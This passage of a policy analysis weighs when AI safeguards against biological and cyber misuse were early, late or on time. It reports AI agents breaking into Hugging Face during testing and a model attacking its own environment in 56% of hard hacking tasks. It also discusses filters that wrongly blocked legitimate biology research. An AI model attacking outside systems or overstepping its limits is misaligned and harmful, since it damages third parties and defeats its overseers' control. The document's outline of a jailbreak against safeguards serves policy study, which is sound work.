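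Safeguards that cover both domains should be ready earlier than either domain alone would require. Suppose the forecast for each domain is centred on month 24 with a standard deviation of 12 months, and a shared safeguard is worth having once there is a 10% chance that at least one threshold has been crossed. For one domain alone, the chance reaches 10% in month 9. If the two dates are independent, the combined chance reaches 10% in month 4, when the chance for each domain is about 5%. The real difference would be smaller, because progress in AI tends to bring both dates forward together.

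Other measures work in only one domain, such as software repairs against cyberattacks and DNA screening against biological attacks. Even with these measures, the danger expected first doesn't always need attention first, as another invented example shows.

| | Cyber measure | Biological measure |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the forecast | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Standard deviation | 4 months | 12 months |
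| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | 4 times | 19 times |
| Chance of a crossing at which it should be ready | 20% | 5% |
| Ready by | Month 9 | Month 4 |
| Lead time | 3 months | 18 months |
| Start | Month 6 | 14 months ago |

If the two dates are independent, biology has only about a 17% chance of crossing its threshold before cyber. The biological precaution should still be ready five months before the cyber one, and preparation for it should have started much earlier, because the biological date is more uncertain, being late would do more harm, and preparation takes longer.

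OpenAI has already declared Astra Critical in cyber, so any worthwhile measure against that ability is already due. The timing rule is now most useful for the upper biological level, because the date is still unknown and many of the precautions have long lead times.

The order matters more when both measures need the same people or money. Health agencies and software maintainers can mostly work at the same time, but a developer's safety team or a small government testing institute may have to choose. Suppose both abilities already exist and one team has to prepare both measures in the table, one after the other. If having a measure in place a month too early is an equal burden in both domains, and we count that burden as 1 unit, then each month without the cyber measure does 4 units of harm and each month without the biological one does 19.

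Total losses would be 426 units if the team did the 18-month biological work first, and 411 if it did the 3-month cyber work first. The team should start with the cyber work, even though each month without the biological measure causes far greater losses, because three months of work ends the cyber losses and delays the biological measure only slightly. If the cyber work took five months, biology should come first. To set its priorities, the team would need good estimates of how long each measure takes and how much loss each month of delay causes. Knowing which ability had appeared first would not help.

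## Were the precautions taken so far early, late or on time?

The companies and governments that acted in 2025 and 2026 did not know when dangerous capabilities would arrive. A precaution that later looks unnecessary may still have been a good decision given the evidence at the time, and a good outcome may have been due to luck.

### Claude Opus 4 and the laboratory trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its name for a stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft. At the time, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

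Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stood in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tried. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next leading model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted to be ready in time, and it expected the first version of the safeguards to need fixing.

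The randomized laboratory trial makes filtering Opus 4 look premature. Novices who could use AI models, including Opus 4 without its filters, completed the core tasks no more often than novices who couldn't. If the unfiltered model barely helped, filtering it can't have prevented much.

But Anthropic could not have known this, because the trial began five weeks after the release and its results came out nine months after the release. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better software around the models could make them more useful.

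Suppose that Opus 4 was well below the threshold and that Anthropic's models crossed it only in September 2026, when the company first judged that one had. This assumption is unfavourable to Anthropic, because it makes the safeguards about 15 months early. If a month late is nine times as bad as a month early, as in the earlier example, being 15 months early was still less bad than being two months late would have been.

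The safeguards were probably early, but defensible as long as they caused little expense or disruption. In 2025 they seem to have caused fairly little. The filters covered only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs moderately and wrongly block some requests. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

### What the filters cost biologists

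The precautions became much more disruptive for users a year later. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch with a crude filter and refine it afterwards because building a more precise one first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

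In August a new filter cut the number of these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the switches had therefore come from requests that the company was later willing to let Fable 5 answer, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. But the filter still caught requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

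OpenAI's users had similar complaints. A researcher says in a post on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that a biology filter stopped OpenAI's coding agent when it was left to work overnight before a deadline. The researcher had reported much the same problem a year earlier. One complaint can't show how common this is, and neither company has published an estimate of the research lost.

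The benefits are just as hard to count. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic blocked some biological work in 2026 without being able to tell whether it was legitimate. Vaccine researchers may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so their requests can look like an attacker's. The company therefore often doesn't know whether blocking a request slightly set back medicine or slightly improved safety.

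Fable 5's filters were better justified than Opus 4's. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, whereas in 2025 it had only been unable to rule this out for Opus 4. Some filter was therefore due by June 2026. The filters were too broad, but Anthropic removed much of the excess within two months.

### Restricting Mythos Preview without a threshold

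Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, although its policy had no cyber threshold that required it to limit access.

SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A competitor that had the same model, and also had no rule against releasing it to everyone, could have done so. Anthropic's example is therefore better evidence that the people who made the decision had good judgement than that their policy was sound.

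The restriction came on time for the danger of newly discovered flaws. It began before the public or any open-weight model had a comparable ability, and it gave defenders a head start. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are still working through the backlog of reports, but a wider release in April would have left them with less time.

For ordinary cybercrime and espionage, the restrictions came too late to make much difference, because attackers were already using weaker models. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model that Anthropic reported up to August 2026 was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on its answers). This may be because the restrictions kept attackers away, or because attackers didn't need better models.

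### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. It considered Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but admitted that they were stricter than ideal.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order used export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for all customers.

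The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

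Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the suspension withheld almost nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. But the company named the models it tested, so others can check the claim more easily. It also reported that CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

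| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few defenders |
| 12 June | The government orders the suspension |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Officials had some reason to order a short pause after what they heard on 12 June. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of public access might have mattered, and they could restore the service later. That argument supports a pause of a few days while specialists compare the model with others. It doesn't easily explain why the pause lasted 18 days, or why the order singled out foreigners, since a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, although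 the report was about Fable 5's safeguards.

The suspension did lead to some changes. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, and an agreed scale might have settled the matter within days.

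Anthropic loosened other safeguards again soon afterwards. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer wrongly blocked cyber requests, partly because it now let the model look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. Finding flaws was the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

The dispute may not be over. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement "a fragile truce", and SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department can impose the restrictions again. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

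### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had more warning in biology than in cyber. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. About a month later, it declared that ChatGPT agent might have reached that level. In cyber, it reached its conclusion about Astra and the Critical level one night and published it the next day, 7 August 2026. It then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

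OpenAI's precautions against misuse by customers were on time. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker could still try many times, so OpenAI added separate filters and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

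The controls came late as a precaution against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before the company had declared any model Critical. Its framework reserved the strictest rules on internal development for that level, but a model that had not officially reached it could already attack outside systems during OpenAI's testing. The threshold was too high for this danger, even if the company applied it carefully.

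OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back a large training run for longer, until 28 August, while it set stricter conditions for the systems the run would use. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in. If so, it already had suitable protections but had not applied them to its own tests. Testers may need to switch off a model's refusals to measure its full ability, but they can still monitor it and isolate it from the internet. Axios later reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, so what the company knew in early July justified stronger isolation.

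OpenAI then tested whether its models would attack the surrounding system when given very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on the last incident, and a different incentive to misbehave could produce a different result.

### American rules on biology

The US government had begun earlier and singled out biology. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

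A month later, researchers published Evo 2, one of the genome models behind the working phages. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each letter:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

This is about 22 times the order's biological threshold, but a forty-fifth of its general one. The lower threshold was therefore well suited to identifying such models before they became more capable. It would not have stopped publication, because the order mainly required developers to report on their models. But governments lack information more than anything else in this area, and the reporting requirement ended just before it would have been useful.

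Screening rules for synthetic DNA took effect for federally funded buyers in April 2025. In early May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research requiring officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version.

The revision was poorly timed, even given what people knew then, because the government left its screening rules unsettled just as Anthropic and OpenAI began treating models as possibly dangerous in biology. The revision was supposed to make screening stricter and easier to enforce, so the result could still be better than the original. Suppliers could also keep screening voluntarily, which limits the damage from the delay.

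### How newer laws treat the two domains

| Law | Status | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon | A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely modelled on California's law | Largely modelled on California's law |
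| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers must assess the risk that a model enables an attack | Developers must assess the risk that a model enables a large, sophisticated attack |

These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish or submit safety plans and to report serious incidents. They largely let the companies decide which safeguards are enough. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the duties in the table.

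California's definition of a catastrophic risk can cover a model's advice to a human attacker in biology, but in cyber it requires the model to act with hardly any human control. The espionage campaign of 2025 might therefore fall outside the definition even if it had cost billions of dollars, because people approved the most important steps. The break-in at Hugging Face met the requirement on human control, since no person directed it, but it did far too little damage to count.

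The wording reflects a common expectation before 2026 that AI would advise people in biology and act by itself in cyber. In most recorded attacks, AI agents have done more than advise, but people have still directed them. The EU's code fits these attacks better because it covers models that enable an attack, even if they don't act alone.

None of these laws replaces the lower threshold for biological models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Evo 2 is below both thresholds. If specialised tools matter more than chatbots for designing pathogens, as the bioengineer in War on the Rocks argues, the main laws on advanced AI focus on the wrong models.

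In cyber, the laws were early. The EU published its code in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Both came before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and well before Mythos Preview, so legislators were acting on forecasts and test results rather than responding to a particular attack.

### Did cyber incidents push biology aside?

SecureBio argues that policymakers often respond to a single surprising release, demonstration or jailbreak. Events in the United States in 2026 fit this description. Mythos Preview moved cyber risk to the top of the government's AI agenda. An executive order on AI and security followed on 2 June, and its measures included a clearing house for software flaws. Ten days later, officials suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. As far as the public record shows, they did not raise the model's biological abilities, which Anthropic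 considered potentially catastrophic.

A government that ranked dangers by expected harm would probably not have taken its most drastic action of the year over a technique that reproduced what older models could do. This doesn't quite prove that officials had the wrong priorities, because Fable 5 was blocking almost every biology question at the time, so its cyber safeguards may have been the more urgent problem.

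Inside Anthropic, too, cyber work may have taken people from other tasks. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from various teams. It released the biology filter in a crude form and did not improve it until August. Anthropic does not say whether the transfers slowed the biology work. If they did, biologists had requests blocked for longer, while protection against biological misuse stayed strict.

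Cyber incidents have also strengthened the case for preparing for biological uplift. SecureBio based its proposals for independent testing and controlled access on the example of Mythos. In September, Anthropic partnered with the US government to set up an access programme for biologists.

The British government funded both biological and cyber defence in October 2026. It is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly as free use of their models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, and £130 million for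 cyber defence. Biology therefore received £165 million of public money, somewhat more than cyber. A further £120 million went to AISI, which tests models in both areas.

The news around the announcement was about cyber. Reid (2026) reported on the Saturday, in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, that governments and companies had rushed on Thursday to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. The biosecurity programme is too large to have been designed in two days, so the flaws can't have caused it, though they probably made it easier to justify.

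Britain is acting before any documented biological attack using AI, but 17 months after a developer first said it could not rule out its AI giving dangerous help. Whether that is early enough depends on how long the new defences take to build. When the government announced the lab, many details of how it would operate were still missing.
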